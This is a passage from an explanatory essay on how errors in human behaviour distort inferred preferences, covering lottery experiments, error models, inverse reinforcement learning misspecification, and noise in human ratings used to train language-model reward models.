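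The experiment used two lists of ten choices between lotteries, each decided by a coin toss. In the first list, the safe lottery paid 30 or 50 Danish crowns. The risky one paid 5 crowns or a larger prize, which rose from 60 crowns in the first row to 220 in the last. Someone who cared only about the average payout would make two safe choices. In the second list, the safe lottery paid 25 or 45 crowns and the larger risky prize rose from 40 to 215, so the same person would make five safe choices. Most people are somewhat averse to risk and would make more safe choices than that in each list. Choosing at random would give five safe choices on average, so errors should make people look more cautious in the first list and bolder in the second.

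Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, invited a random sample of adults to take part over the internet. In May 2008, 2,334 people completed the first experiment, and 1,396 of them returned for the second in June 2009. Afterward, the software picked one of each person's rows at random and paid out the lottery they had chosen in it. Participants also had ten minutes to solve 20 puzzles in which they completed a pattern of symbols, and the number they solved was the measure of cognitive ability. The researchers left out anyone who had chosen the same side in every row.

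The link reversed as predicted. People who solved more puzzles made fewer safe choices in the first list (correlation −0.073) and more in the second (0.114). The reversal also appeared among the 905 people who remained in both samples (−0.120 and 0.084). A real difference in attitudes to risk would be unlikely to change direction between two such similar lists.

These effects are small. An increase of one standard deviation in the puzzle score was associated with about 0.14 fewer safe choices in the first list and at most 0.2 more in the second. The straight lines that Andersson and colleagues fitted to the data are also consistent with the error explanation. Extended to a puzzle score of zero, they predict 4.8 safe choices in the first list and 5.0 in the second, close to the average of five that someone picking at random would make in each.

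The reversal does not establish what kind of error people made. Earlier experiments had suggested that some people like to switch near the middle of a list, which would also pull their counts towards five. Andersson and colleagues found essentially the same results when they looked only at people who switched exactly once. Slips on individual rows can't easily explain that, because someone who picks at random on 30% of rows answers all ten without a mistake only one time in five. These people more likely erred in deciding where to switch.

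The difference matters for policy. People with lower cognitive ability are less likely to own shares. If they avoid shares because they dislike risk, a campaign to persuade them to buy would work against their preferences. Andersson and colleagues argue that such a campaign may be justified if these people are making mistakes instead. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, since it did not observe anyone deciding whether to buy shares.

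### Economists' models of error

Designers can also correct for errors after collecting the data, but they need a model of how the errors arise. Economists mainly use three such models, and each predicts errors in different rows.

In the tremble model, a person picks at random with a fixed probability and otherwise takes the better option, so errors are as common in obvious choices as in close ones. This is close to the constant rate of slips described earlier and is the model behind the ten-row example.

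Another approach adds noise to the utilities. The person misjudges the difference between the two options, so errors cluster in the rows where the options are close in utility. Economists call this a Fechner model if the noise follows a bell curve. The Luce model uses the softmax rule instead.

In the third model, the person's taste varies. They may be more cautious on one row than on the next, but they always choose the option they prefer at that moment.

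The choice between these models affects the estimates. Apesteguia and Ballester, in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, show that when noise is added to utility, the model can predict that a more cautious person will take the safe option less often. The third row of the first Danish list illustrates the problem. It offers 30 or 50 crowns against 5 or 80. A standard formula for the utility of a prize of x crowns is

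utility = x^(1 − γ) ÷ (1 − γ)

where γ measures risk aversion. A person with γ = 0 cares only about the average payout, and higher values mean more caution. (At γ = 1, the formula is replaced by the logarithm of x.) With this formula, anyone whose γ is above about 0.13 should prefer the safe lottery. The table gives the probability of choosing it, using the softmax rule with β = 1 for the noise in utility and a moderate spread for the varying taste.

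| Risk aversion (γ) | Noise added to utility | Taste that varies around γ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 75% |
| 1 | 66% | 93% |
| 2 | 52% | over 99% |
| 3 | 50% | over 99% |

In the middle column, an extremely cautious person appears to choose each lottery about half the time. As γ rises, the utilities get closer together, so a fixed amount of noise outweighs the difference between them. If someone took the safe lottery two times in three, an observer couldn't tell from this row whether that person was slightly or very cautious. When taste varies instead, more caution always means more safe choices.

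Andersson and colleagues reduced this problem by dividing each difference in utility by the gap between the best and worst prizes in the row. This removes the fall in the row above, but it also makes stakes less useful as a test. With this utility formula, multiplying every prize by ten leaves the divided difference unchanged, so the model no longer predicts fewer choice errors when more money is at stake.

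The model with varying tastes also fails to explain some choices. In the first row of the second Danish list, the risky lottery pays less than the safe one whichever way the coin lands. No attitude to risk could make it attractive to someone who wants more money, so the model gives it a probability of zero. Some people will choose it anyway, and the model needs a tremble to account for them. Because no taste explains that choice, rows like this are useful for revealing errors when the observer doesn't know the person's taste.

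Andersson and colleagues fitted a model with noise in utility to 27,920 choices from both lists. When they assumed that everyone was equally noisy, each extra puzzle solved lowered estimated risk aversion by 0.008 (standard error 0.005). When they let noise vary with puzzle scores and other characteristics, this effect shrank to 0.004 (standard error 0.004), and people who solved more puzzles were clearly less noisy. The first estimate was barely distinguishable from zero, so the drop is weaker evidence than the reversal between the lists.

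In *Robust Inference in Risk Elicitation Tasks* (Andersson, Holm and colleagues, 2018), the same team reanalysed the data using a model with varying tastes and a tremble. Once the model allowed noise to differ between people, puzzle scores again predicted noise but not risk aversion. Combining two lists with opposite biases reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. A designer would have to know people's attitudes to risk beforehand to balance a list perfectly.

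Allowing for noise can also uncover a preference. In the 2018 analysis, older people made noisier choices, which partly hid their lower aversion to risk. Allowing for noise hardly changed several links between personality and risk aversion, which suggests that noise did not produce them.

Other researchers disagree about whether errors explain the link between cognitive ability and risk preferences. Amador, Brañas-Garza and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive abilities and risk-taking*, ran a separate experiment and also attributed the link to errors. But Drouvelis and Lohse (2020), in *Cognitive abilities and risk taking*, let participants revise their first choice in a simple lottery task, controlled for errors, and still found a strong correlation between cognitive ability and risk preferences.

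Letting people revise their choices is a good test for slips and hasty decisions, so this result seriously challenges the view that noise explains everything. It is less informative about systematic bias, because someone who misunderstands a lottery will probably still misunderstand it a few minutes later and leave the choice unchanged. The remaining correlation could therefore reflect either taste or a repeated mistake.

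### Separating costs from noise in movement

Slips are easier to study in movement, where researchers can measure how far a hand lands from its target. But people also plan around their own slips, which makes their preferences harder to infer. For example, a man may set a full cup of coffee well away from the edge of a table because he knows his hand is unsteady and missing by a few centimetres matters much more near the edge, even if he has no liking for the middle itself.

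Inverse optimal control applies inverse planning to continuous movements like this one. The observer assumes that the person moves so as to keep both effort and distance from the target low, and uses the path of the hand to infer how much each matters to the person. In *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics of the Human Sensorimotor System*, Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021) extended this method to account for the fact that stronger commands to the muscles produce more variable movements and that people judge larger quantities less precisely.

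A person may move slowly to save effort or to be more accurate. If the observer's model leaves out the extra noise in fast movements, the observer can explain the slowness only by overestimating how much the person dislikes effort or by adding some other penalty to the model.

The observer also sees only where the hand went, not where the person thought it was. For each candidate set of costs, Schultheis and colleagues' method works out how an ideal person with those costs would move and update their estimate of the hand's position. At each step of the recorded movement, it then updates its own estimate of what the person believed and calculates how probable the next position was. It selects the costs that make the whole movement most probable.

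The method recovered the true costs from simulated movements, and the researchers then applied it to data from a human experiment. In their examples, they treated the amount of noise as known and inferred only the costs. They argue that movement scientists usually know the noise better than the costs. Someone watching a shopper or a driver rarely has that advantage.

In *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors*, Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024) infer the noise as well. They model how precisely a person sees the target, where the person expects targets to be, how variable their movements are, and what they count as a cost. They assume the person chooses the aim with the lowest average cost across all the places the target might be and the hand might land. Finding this aim normally takes so much computation that researchers restrict themselves to a few convenient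 cost functions. Straub and colleagues trained a neural network to find it quickly. For a typical set of 60 trials, they could then draw 20,000 samples of the person's likely characteristics in ten seconds.

On simulated data, the method recovered values close to the true ones. It also showed that expectations and costs can be hard to tell apart. Someone whose throws keep falling short may expect the target to be nearer than it is, or may dislike the effort of throwing further. Making the ball heavier could separate these explanations, because it should shorten the throws more if effort is the reason. Straub and colleagues also fitted their model to people's behaviour in three experiments. It could account for responses that fell short or drifted towards the average, although nobody knows the true costs in those experiments.

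### Scoring the choice and the execution separately

Most tasks produce one result, which depends on both the quality of the decision and the skill of the movement. Dundon, Colas and colleagues (2023), in *Decision heuristics in contexts integrating action selection and execution*, designed a game that scores the two separately. In each round, players chose one of two boats and steered it to a dock, earning more if they used less fuel. Each boat could accelerate in only three directions, so for any route one boat was the better choice, and the researchers could score that choice before the player moved the boat. They scored the steering by counting changes of direction and measuring how well players controlled their speed.

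One boat was harder to steer because its keys did not match the directions it moved. The 53 players each played 360 rounds. They chose the easier boat 62% of the time and the better-suited boat 62% of the time. Making an action harder is an imperfect test for slips because it can also change what people choose to do, as the players' preference for the easier boat illustrates.

Response times revealed how players chose a boat in Dundon and colleagues' game, which the choices alone could not. A player could simply take the boat whose direction was closest to a straight line to the dock, or plan the whole route with each boat and compare the fuel. Dundon and colleagues designed the game so that both methods always led to the same boat, but the methods differed in which rounds were close calls. Players should slow down on the rounds that were close by their own method.

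Using a drift-diffusion model, the researchers classified 14 players as following the rule and 19 as planning routes. The other 20 fitted neither description.

| Group | Chose the better-suited boat | Chose the easier boat | Typical time to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 72% | 54% | 1.8 seconds |
| Route planning | 68% | 58% | 2.3 seconds |
| Neither | 49% | 73% | 1.1 seconds |

The third group chose the better boat no more often than chance, but its members got better at steering as they played. Their bias towards the easier boat and their quick decisions suggest that they were avoiding effort. An observer who saw only their rising scores might have concluded that they were learning to choose well, and their record of choices alone could look like random error.

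The classification of the other two groups is less secure. When the researchers repeated it with a different statistical method, 79% of the classifications matched. As a further check, they looked at routes that required a turn, which should take longer to plan. The route planners slowed down on these routes when the easier boat was the better choice, while the rule followers did not. This difference did not appear when the harder boat was the better choice.

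### When the other person responds

In a repeated interaction, unlike in the cases so far, the observer's conclusion can affect the person being observed, because someone punished for a slip may stop cooperating. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (Mahadew and Shock, 2026) studies this in simulations of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. Each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player nothing.

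In their version, chance sometimes flips a player's intended action into the opposite one. One type of simulated player assumes every action was intended. The other type treats the partner's intention as hidden and the action as a noisy sign of it. It knows how often actions flip, and it learns from experience how the partner tends to respond.

Bayes' rule then determines how forgiving this player should be. Suppose 10% of actions flip. If the player was 95% sure that its partner meant to cooperate, it is still 68% sure after seeing a defection. If it was only 80% sure, its confidence falls to 31%. After a single defection, the player should assume an accident only if its earlier confidence was above 1 minus the flip rate, a threshold that is 90% here and rises as flips become rarer.

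A player can tell slips from hostility better by looking at several rounds together. Mahadew and Shock derive the largest number of defections that the player should blame on chance. At the level of trust that players developed in the simulations, this limit was two out of five for flip rates of 5%, 10% and 15%. A cooperative partner would stay within it at least 97% of the time, and a hostile one less than 3% of the time. The player can therefore separate the two very well, as long as the partner's intention stays the same.

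The benefit of inferring intentions depended on the partner. Mahadew and Shock report that it had a consistent advantage over taking actions at face value against Tit-for-Tat, a fixed strategy that copies the other player's last move, but that this advantage disappeared by a flip rate of 25%. The advantage must be modest, because the two versions they selected both averaged 2.57 points per round at a flip rate of 10% in the shorter runs used to tune the players. Against an exploitable strategy, the more forgiving player did slightly worse because it took longer to start exploiting its partner.

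At a flip rate of 5%, two players of the forgiving type cooperated more than the other type. Their cooperation fell sharply between 10% and 15%, and at 15% both players cooperated in only a quarter of rounds. They could still tell slips from hostility, but there was more real hostility. The learned probability that a partner would keep intending to cooperate for five rounds was 79% at a flip rate of 5%, 61% at 10%, and 26% at 15%. Each retaliation gave the other player a good reason to retaliate, so a run of accidents could turn two cooperative players into hostile ones.

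Mahadew and Shock gave only the forgiving players the true flip rate, so part of any advantage may come from this extra information. They suggest that a future version could estimate the rate and the partner's intentions together. It would have to infer both from the same actions, and a partner who defects one time in ten by accident looks much like one who does so on purpose.

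## Measuring how far a wrong error model distorts utilities

The forgiving players in Mahadew and Shock's simulations knew exactly how often chance flipped an action. A designer who studies real people knows only roughly how often they err, and any error model will be wrong in some respect. The designer therefore needs to know how much a mistake in the model shifts the inferred utilities, and whether that shift would change what a system does for the person.

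### A nearly correct model and a badly wrong reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a nearly correct model of a person leads to a nearly correct reward. They measured the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

divergence = Σ P(action, in truth) × ln(P(action, in truth) ÷ P(action, as assumed))

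Both probabilities are for a person with the true reward, and the sum runs over all actions. The divergence is zero if the assumed behaviour matches the real behaviour. Suppose a woman prefers tea to coffee by a utility gap of 6 and chooses with β = 0.5, so she takes tea 95.3% of the time. A designer who assumes β = 1 expects someone with that gap to take it 99.8% of the time. The divergence is about 0.10.

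Hong and colleagues' first result applies when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any assumed model and any set of observations, they can construct a person whose behaviour is as close to the model as you like, but the squared distance between that person's true reward and the inferred one is more than half the largest possible.

In their example, an action is any number from 0 to 1, such as the setting of a lamp's dimmer. A parameter θ describes the person's taste, from dim light at 0 to bright light at 1. The observer sees a single setting, at full brightness, and uses the softmax rule to infer that θ is close to 1. The person actually likes dim light, but has a quirk that makes a tiny range of settings at the very top of the dial a billion times more likely than the softmax rule predicts. If this range is a trillionth of the dial, the person lands in it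 only about six times in 10,000. The divergence from the softmax rule is then about 0.01, and would be smaller for a narrower range, yet the inferred θ is wrong by almost the whole scale.

For a longer record, the construction adds a quirk at every setting the observer saw. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, and I agree. The quirks have to match the data exactly, and someone who had them would rarely produce that data. The result shows that no guarantee can cover every conceivable person, but it gives little reason to expect large errors in the utilities inferred for ordinary people.

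### When a better model gives a better reward

Hong and colleagues' second result is more hopeful, but it requires each action's probability to be strongly log-concave in the reward parameter. This means that a plot of the logarithm of the probability against the parameter must bend downwards everywhere, by at least some fixed amount c. An action that becomes less likely as the reward changes therefore can't become more likely again as the reward keeps changing in the same direction. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because the chocolate improves.

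If both the true and the assumed behaviour meet this condition, then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average divergence

The divergence is averaged over the situations the person encounters. Halving it halves the upper bound on the error in the inferred utilities, so it is worth working on better models of people.

The limit's usefulness to a designer depends on c, which is small when behaviour barely responds to the reward. The table applies the formula to the woman at the drinks machine, whose β is 0.5 although the designer assumes it is 1.

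| Range of gaps the designer considers | Her true gap | Inferred gap | Divergence | Squared error | Limit on the squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| 0 to 6 | 6 | 3 | 0.10 | 9 | 78 |

The limit in the second row is useless because no estimate between 0 and 6 could have a squared error above 36. People who care a lot nearly always choose the same thing, so a small change in how often they choose it corresponds to a large change in the inferred gap.

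The condition can also fail in ordinary cases. Hong and colleagues describe a walker on a three-by-three grid who gets θ or 10 − θ, whichever is larger, for going up. Going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. A constant rate of slips can also break the condition. If the woman hits the wrong button 5% of the time, her chance of pressing "coffee" levels off near 5% as her preference for tea grows, and the condition fails once the gap exceeds about 2.9. Hong and colleagues warn that a designer who relies on the limit when the condition fails could infer a disastrously wrong reward without noticing.

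### Experiments with simulated and human players

Hong and colleagues tested how the error grows in practice. In three small gridworlds, an agent could walk past lava to a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. It moved in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The observer inferred the goal's value, assuming the agent was noisy but otherwise planned well. In fact, some agents underestimated how often they would stray, which made them too willing to pass the lava. Others were short-sighted and too willing to stop at the waypoint.

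The error in the inferred value grew with the divergence, but less than proportionally, which is much better than the theory alone guarantees. Hong and colleagues also prove a limit on the divergence caused by a wrong discount factor (the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay). With the gridworld's five actions, rewards of up to 4 and a discount factor of 0.98, the limit is 667 for an agent that uses 0.97 instead. That is too high to rule out any divergence of practical interest, so the experiments are the stronger evidence.

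The second set of experiments used Lunar Lander, a game where the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's position. Some simulated pilots misjudged how strongly the engines pushed the craft sideways, and others were still learning to fly. Again, smaller divergences went with smaller errors in the inferred position.

Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing a version with simpler controls and trained a program to imitate them. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed good piloting would infer the wrong position for the pad. The researchers gradually changed the assumed model from a near-perfect pilot to the imitation of the human players. The inferred position became more accurate as the model became more accurate, and they saw no sign that a small error in the model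 could ruin the estimate.

These results are encouraging for simple tasks, but the observer had to infer only one number in each. The last experiment also improved the observer's model by gradually mixing in the correct one. Researchers who refine a model of real people don't know the correct model, and may fix one error while introducing another.

### Which wrong assumptions are tolerable

Squared error is a questionable measure of harm. The woman with a gap of 6 has a squared error of 9 only because the designer has halved her utilities, but halving them changes none of the choices a machine would make for her alone. Mistaking a gap of 0.01 in favour of tea for a gap of 0.01 in favour of coffee produces a very small squared error, but it would lead the machine to choose the wrong drink.

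Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate therefore ask whether the inferred reward gives the same ranking of policies as the true one, or at least the same best policy. Their paper *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) works out exactly which mistakes preserve these. If the observer assumes that people behave optimally, no mistake in that assumption is safe. Some mistakes are safe under the softmax rule, as the table shows for a system that acts in the same environment where it observed the person.

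| What is wrong with the softmax model | What the inferred reward still gets right |
|---|---|
| Only the value of β | The order of all policies |
| The pattern of errors, but the person still takes the best action most often in every situation | The best policy |
| The person takes some other action most often in some situations | Nothing guaranteed |
| The discount factor, or the probabilities of what actions lead to | Nothing guaranteed |

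The second row fits the woman whose slips all land on "coffee." She still gets tea most often, so a softmax model correctly identifies her favourite, but it wrongly ranks coffee above chocolate. The third row fits the woman who has misread the labels.

The last row is the most surprising. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that even a tiny mistake in the discount factor, which is hard to measure in people, can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. They measure this error on a scale where 0 means that two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 means that they rank them in reverse. However close the assumed discount factor is to the true one, the observer can't guarantee an error below 0.5.

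For example, suppose an observer assumes that a walker has a discount factor of 0.98, and considers a reward function that gives +980 for entering a park and −1,000 for leaving it one step later. From the entrance, the penalty is worth −0.98 × 1,000 = −980, so the two values cancel. They don't affect the predicted behaviour, and the observer can't rule them out. But if the walker's discount factor is really 0.99, the penalty is worth −990 and a visit has a net value of −10. A system that adopted this reward function and planned with the correct factor would steer the walker around the park. If both values were a thousand times larger, they would still cancel at 0.98, but a visit would have a net value of −10,000 at 0.99.

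A mistake about the consequences of actions has a similar effect. Suppose the observer believes that a ferry is on time half the time. The observer will then expect the same behaviour from a traveller who gets 1 from every crossing and one who gets 101 from a punctual crossing and −99 from a late one, since both average 1. If the ferry is really on time 51% of the time, a crossing is worth an average of 3 to the second traveller.

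Different assumptions explain the apparent conflict between these results and Hong and colleagues' finding that small mistakes about discounting did little damage. Hong and colleagues assumed that only one reward fits the data best, and their gridworld had a single unknown number, which left no room for huge rewards and penalties that cancel out. Skalse and Abate consider every possible reward, but they accept that restricting the candidates can remove the bad cases, provided the true reward is still among them. A designer who can justify a short list of things the person might care about is therefore in a much better position than one who lets a neural network assign a value to every possible move.

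*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) supports the top row of the table. It covers maximum-entropy models, in which people follow the softmax rule and plan expecting to keep following it. In these models too, a wrong noise level only rescales the inferred differences in reward. This rescaling can still do harm when a system adds up different people's utilities, as the office drinks example showed.

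### Biases that help and biases that mislead

Chan and colleagues found that short-sighted agents revealed more about their rewards than rational agents did, provided the observer knew their bias. Overoptimism can help in the same way. A rational agent beside a hole in the ice moves away from it whichever of two rewards is larger, but an overoptimistic agent heads for the larger reward despite the risk of falling in, so its move shows the observer which reward is larger.

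Chan and colleagues also prove that in some cases a complete record of softmax choices identifies the reward, while a complete record of rational choices reveals nothing about it. They suggest training people to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot, but this would help only if people kept to the bias the robot assumed.

The same behaviour can mislead an observer who gets the bias wrong. In one set of tests, the agent had one of 64 possible rewards, so an observer who ignored its behaviour would give the true reward a probability of 1 in 64. Observers who treated biased agents as merely noisy sometimes gave the true reward a lower probability than that.

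### Why good prediction is not enough

A designer can't calculate Hong and colleagues' divergence for a real person, because it depends on the person's true reward. Checking the fitted model's predictions isn't a substitute, because a model can predict behaviour well even when its inferred utilities are wrong. In the second row of the drinks table, the inferred gap of 3 predicts exactly how often the woman takes tea, although the true gap is 6.

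Long plans make this problem worse. Suppose a man with an injured knee does dull exercises every morning for 60 days so that he can play tennis on the 61st. A model in which he enjoys the exercises predicts 60 of the 61 days correctly. A second model has the right goal, tennis, but sets his discipline too low, so it predicts that he will skip three mornings and gets 58 days right. A designer who chose by predictive accuracy would pick the first model, and an assistant built on it would turn down a treatment that healed the knee overnight.

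For the maximum-entropy models, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* shows how to construct a reward that fits any behaviour in which every action has a nonzero probability. The reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. A driver who turns left at a junction 90% of the time and right 10% of the time gets −0.11 for turning left and −2.3 for turning right. If the model is correct, this reward can also be used to compare policies, as long as the roads and the discount factor stay the same. But if the roads change, it misleads in the same way as the reward for turning left at the closed bridge.

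In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) reach the same conclusion for all the standard models. When the model is right, the remaining ambiguity in the reward is harmless in the environment where the observer learned it, but may not be harmless in a new one. Chan and colleagues' driving simulation shows that performance scores can hide most of the error in an inferred reward. When the observed driver planned three steps ahead, the inferred reward had a similarity of 0.999 to the true one, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and a car that optimised it scored 0.94 on the true reward. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, the similarity was only 0.35, but the car still scored 0.86.

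Testing in changed situations is therefore more informative than testing in more situations like the original ones. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the observer choose the conditions under which an expert demonstrates a task, such as the friction of an object or the state of a road. Their method picks the conditions that would reveal the most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. It learned an equally transferable reward from up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives they tried.

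Their guarantees assume that the expert acts optimally apart from a known level of noise, and weaken as the expert departs from that assumption. Changing the conditions also can't reveal a mistake that the person makes in all of them. The woman who misreads the labels will misread them on every machine of the same make, so a model that assigns her a preference for coffee will correctly predict each new press.

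### What the person knew and the record omits

Behaviour can look mistaken because the observer lacks information that the person had. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Treatment A is best for the 25% of patients with low blood pressure, and treatment B is best for the rest. The doctors always choose correctly, but the record leaves out blood pressure. An observer using standard inference concludes that B is the better treatment and that the doctors get it wrong a quarter of the time. A system that acted on this conclusion would give B to everyone, including the patients who need A.

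Benac and colleagues developed a way to estimate how much information might be missing from the record. They first infer one reward for all patients from the recorded facts. They then hold this reward fixed and look for the smallest adjustments for each patient that would make the doctors' decisions look optimal. Large adjustments suggest that the record omits something important.

In simulated navigation tasks, the adjustments averaged 1.2 and 1.1 when the record left out one yes-or-no fact, and 2.7 when it left out two. The researchers also applied the method to real intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure:

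| What the observer could see | Decisions matched before adjustment | Decisions matched after adjustment | Size of adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 55% | 90% | 13.7 |
| Time and some uninformative measurements | 55% | 91% | 13.6 |
| Everything in the record | 63% | 89% | 5.6 |

The adjustment shrank when the researchers added informative measurements and hardly changed when they added uninformative ones. Even with the full record, the shared reward matched only 63% of decisions, so the doctors may have been using unrecorded bedside observations.

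The doctors may also have been making mistakes. Benac and colleagues assume that the doctors were close to optimal, so their method counts real errors as missing information, whereas the standard method assumes the opposite and counts missing information as error. To find out which assumption fits a particular hospital better, someone would have to ask the doctors what they saw, or record what they see in future cases.

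### Testing an inference on people whose utilities are known

Since nobody can look up a real person's utilities, the most practical check is to run the whole inference on simulated people. A designer can do this before collecting any real data:

1. Invent people with known utilities. Include some for whom the right decision is a close call.
2. Give them errors that real people plausibly make, at several strengths. Let some of them act on facts that the record will omit.
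3. Generate as much behaviour as the real record will contain, and infer utilities from it with each error model under consideration.
4. Use the inferred utilities to make a decision in a new situation. Calculate how much true utility the person loses compared with the best decision, and compare this with the loss from ignoring the behaviour altogether.
5. Change the simulated errors and the assumed error model separately, and look for combinations that lose a lot.

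Suppose a drinks machine has run out of tea and must either serve coffee or make the customer wait for more tea, which lowers the customer's utility by 2. Half the customers prefer tea to coffee by 4, so they should wait, and the other half prefer it by 1, so they should get coffee. Everyone has β = 1, and the machine has recorded enough earlier presses that sampling error is negligible. The table shows the average loss per customer for different rates of slips.

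| True slip rate | Machine assumes no slips | Machine assumes 10% | Machine assumes 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A machine that ignored the earlier presses would make everyone wait, for an average loss of 0.5. If people slip 20% of the time, a machine that assumes 10% loses more than that, because it underestimates how much the first group wants tea. If they slip 10% of the time, all three assumptions work equally well. The designer therefore doesn't need a precise slip rate, only to know whether it is nearer 10% or 20%. Changing the size of the buttons would help to determine this, but recording more presses of the same buttons would not.

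The test covers only the errors the designer thought to simulate. If a customer prefers tea by 4 but has misread the labels, all three versions of the machine will serve her coffee at once, at a loss of 2. The table doesn't show this loss because the simulation included no customers who misread the labels.

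## Noise in the human ratings that train language models

A customer who buys coffee from a drinks machine after misreading the labels appears in the record to like coffee. People who rate language models' responses can mislead a designer through similar mistakes. Training on their ratings is now the most common use of inferred preferences. Developers fit reward models to raters' comparisons of two responses or to their scores for single responses.

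Ratings contain all the errors described so far. Suppose a rater compares two answers to a tax question and would prefer the accurate one if she thought it over. She makes a choice error if she wavers and chooses the other answer, and a slip if she clicks the wrong side. She makes a planning error if she has the scale backwards, and all her ratings will be reversed until she notices.

A systematic bias is harder to spot because many raters share it. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice. Most people think Linda is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist activist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every activist bank teller is also a bank teller. If raters reward responses that make this mistake, hiring more raters will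 only increase the reward model's confidence in it.

A rater may also have to answer despite having no preference between two responses. This problem did not arise with the drinks machine, because the customer always wanted some drink.

### Answers with no preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check whether ratings express preferences before working out how to combine them. They draw on sixty years of survey research. In 1964, for example, Converse found that on several political issues, people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly related. Later researchers found that answers changed greatly when a survey offered "I don't know" as an option.

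Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four kinds. In each example below, one person scored the same response more than once on a 100-point scale.

| Kind of answer | What lies behind it | Example | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the rater answers because the task requires it | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
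| Constructed preference | A judgement made on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artifact | A failure of the task, such as not reading the response | A reply that only repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
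| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps an unsettled one | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person scored 63 and 85 | Train on it |

Non-attitudes do little harm when everyone who rates a pair chooses at random. The reward model then learns that the two responses are equally good, which is as close to the truth as it can get. Non-attitudes do more harm when mixed with real preferences. If 40% of raters have no view and choose at random, at least a fifth of the answers will favor the worse response. The inferred gap between the two responses then can't exceed 1.4, the same ceiling that a 20% slip rate produced in the drinks machine example. If something irrelevant, such as which response comes first, sways the raters who have no view, the reward model may learn to reward it.

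### Testing whether raters are consistent

A genuine preference should stay the same under irrelevant changes, so Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests. Asking the same question again later can reveal non-attitudes, and rewording it can reveal constructed preferences. Swapping the order of the responses catches raters who aren't trying hard. Asking about several items that involve the same value shows whether a rater has a coherent position on it.

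None of these tests can detect a rater who consistently answers a different question from the one asked. For example, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, and both can pass every test.

The researchers applied the first two tests to existing data. For the repetition test, they used PRISM, a collection of people's scores for language models' replies. They found 44 cases in which someone had given the same reply from the same model scores at least 15 points apart, with an average difference of 35 points. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. Because they looked only at inconsistent scores, these proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole.

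The labels also depend heavily on the researchers' judgement. They called a case a non-attitude when they could not think of a plausible preference that would explain the scores, so it is unsurprising that all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like got that label. A score of 10 for a polite greeting could also be the result of a slip, or of comparison with a better greeting that the rater had just seen.

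To study rewording, Ghafouri and colleagues used a dataset from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. They picked out seven pairs of similar requests and judged three of the pairs to be equivalent. Even in those three, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

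Only some of these inconsistencies averaged out. For the reactor requests, the average rating was 80 with one wording and 65 with the other. For two questions about finding security flaws in an app, 22% of raters also gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the averages were 48 and 49.

In each of the other four pairs, one request was supposed to be more harmful than the other. Raters put the pair in the wrong order by more than 15 points in 7.9% of cases. But a single researcher decided which order was right, so some of these raters may have disagreed with that judgment.

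### What changes when inconsistent raters are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out highly inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests, and moves average ratings by 13.2 points. Both figures need some unpacking, starting with how they measured inconsistency. They grouped the PluriHarms requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each rater

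inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within a theme ÷ variance expected in a random set of the rater's scores

They interpret a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences, because the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across themes. But the requests within a theme differ from one another. A person who gives 90 to everything about weapons and 10 to everything about gossip gets a ratio close to 0. Someone who reads more carefully might give 20 to a question about the history of weapons and 90 to a request for help building one, and make similar distinctions about gossip. That person's ratio would be near 1, although their views may be stable.

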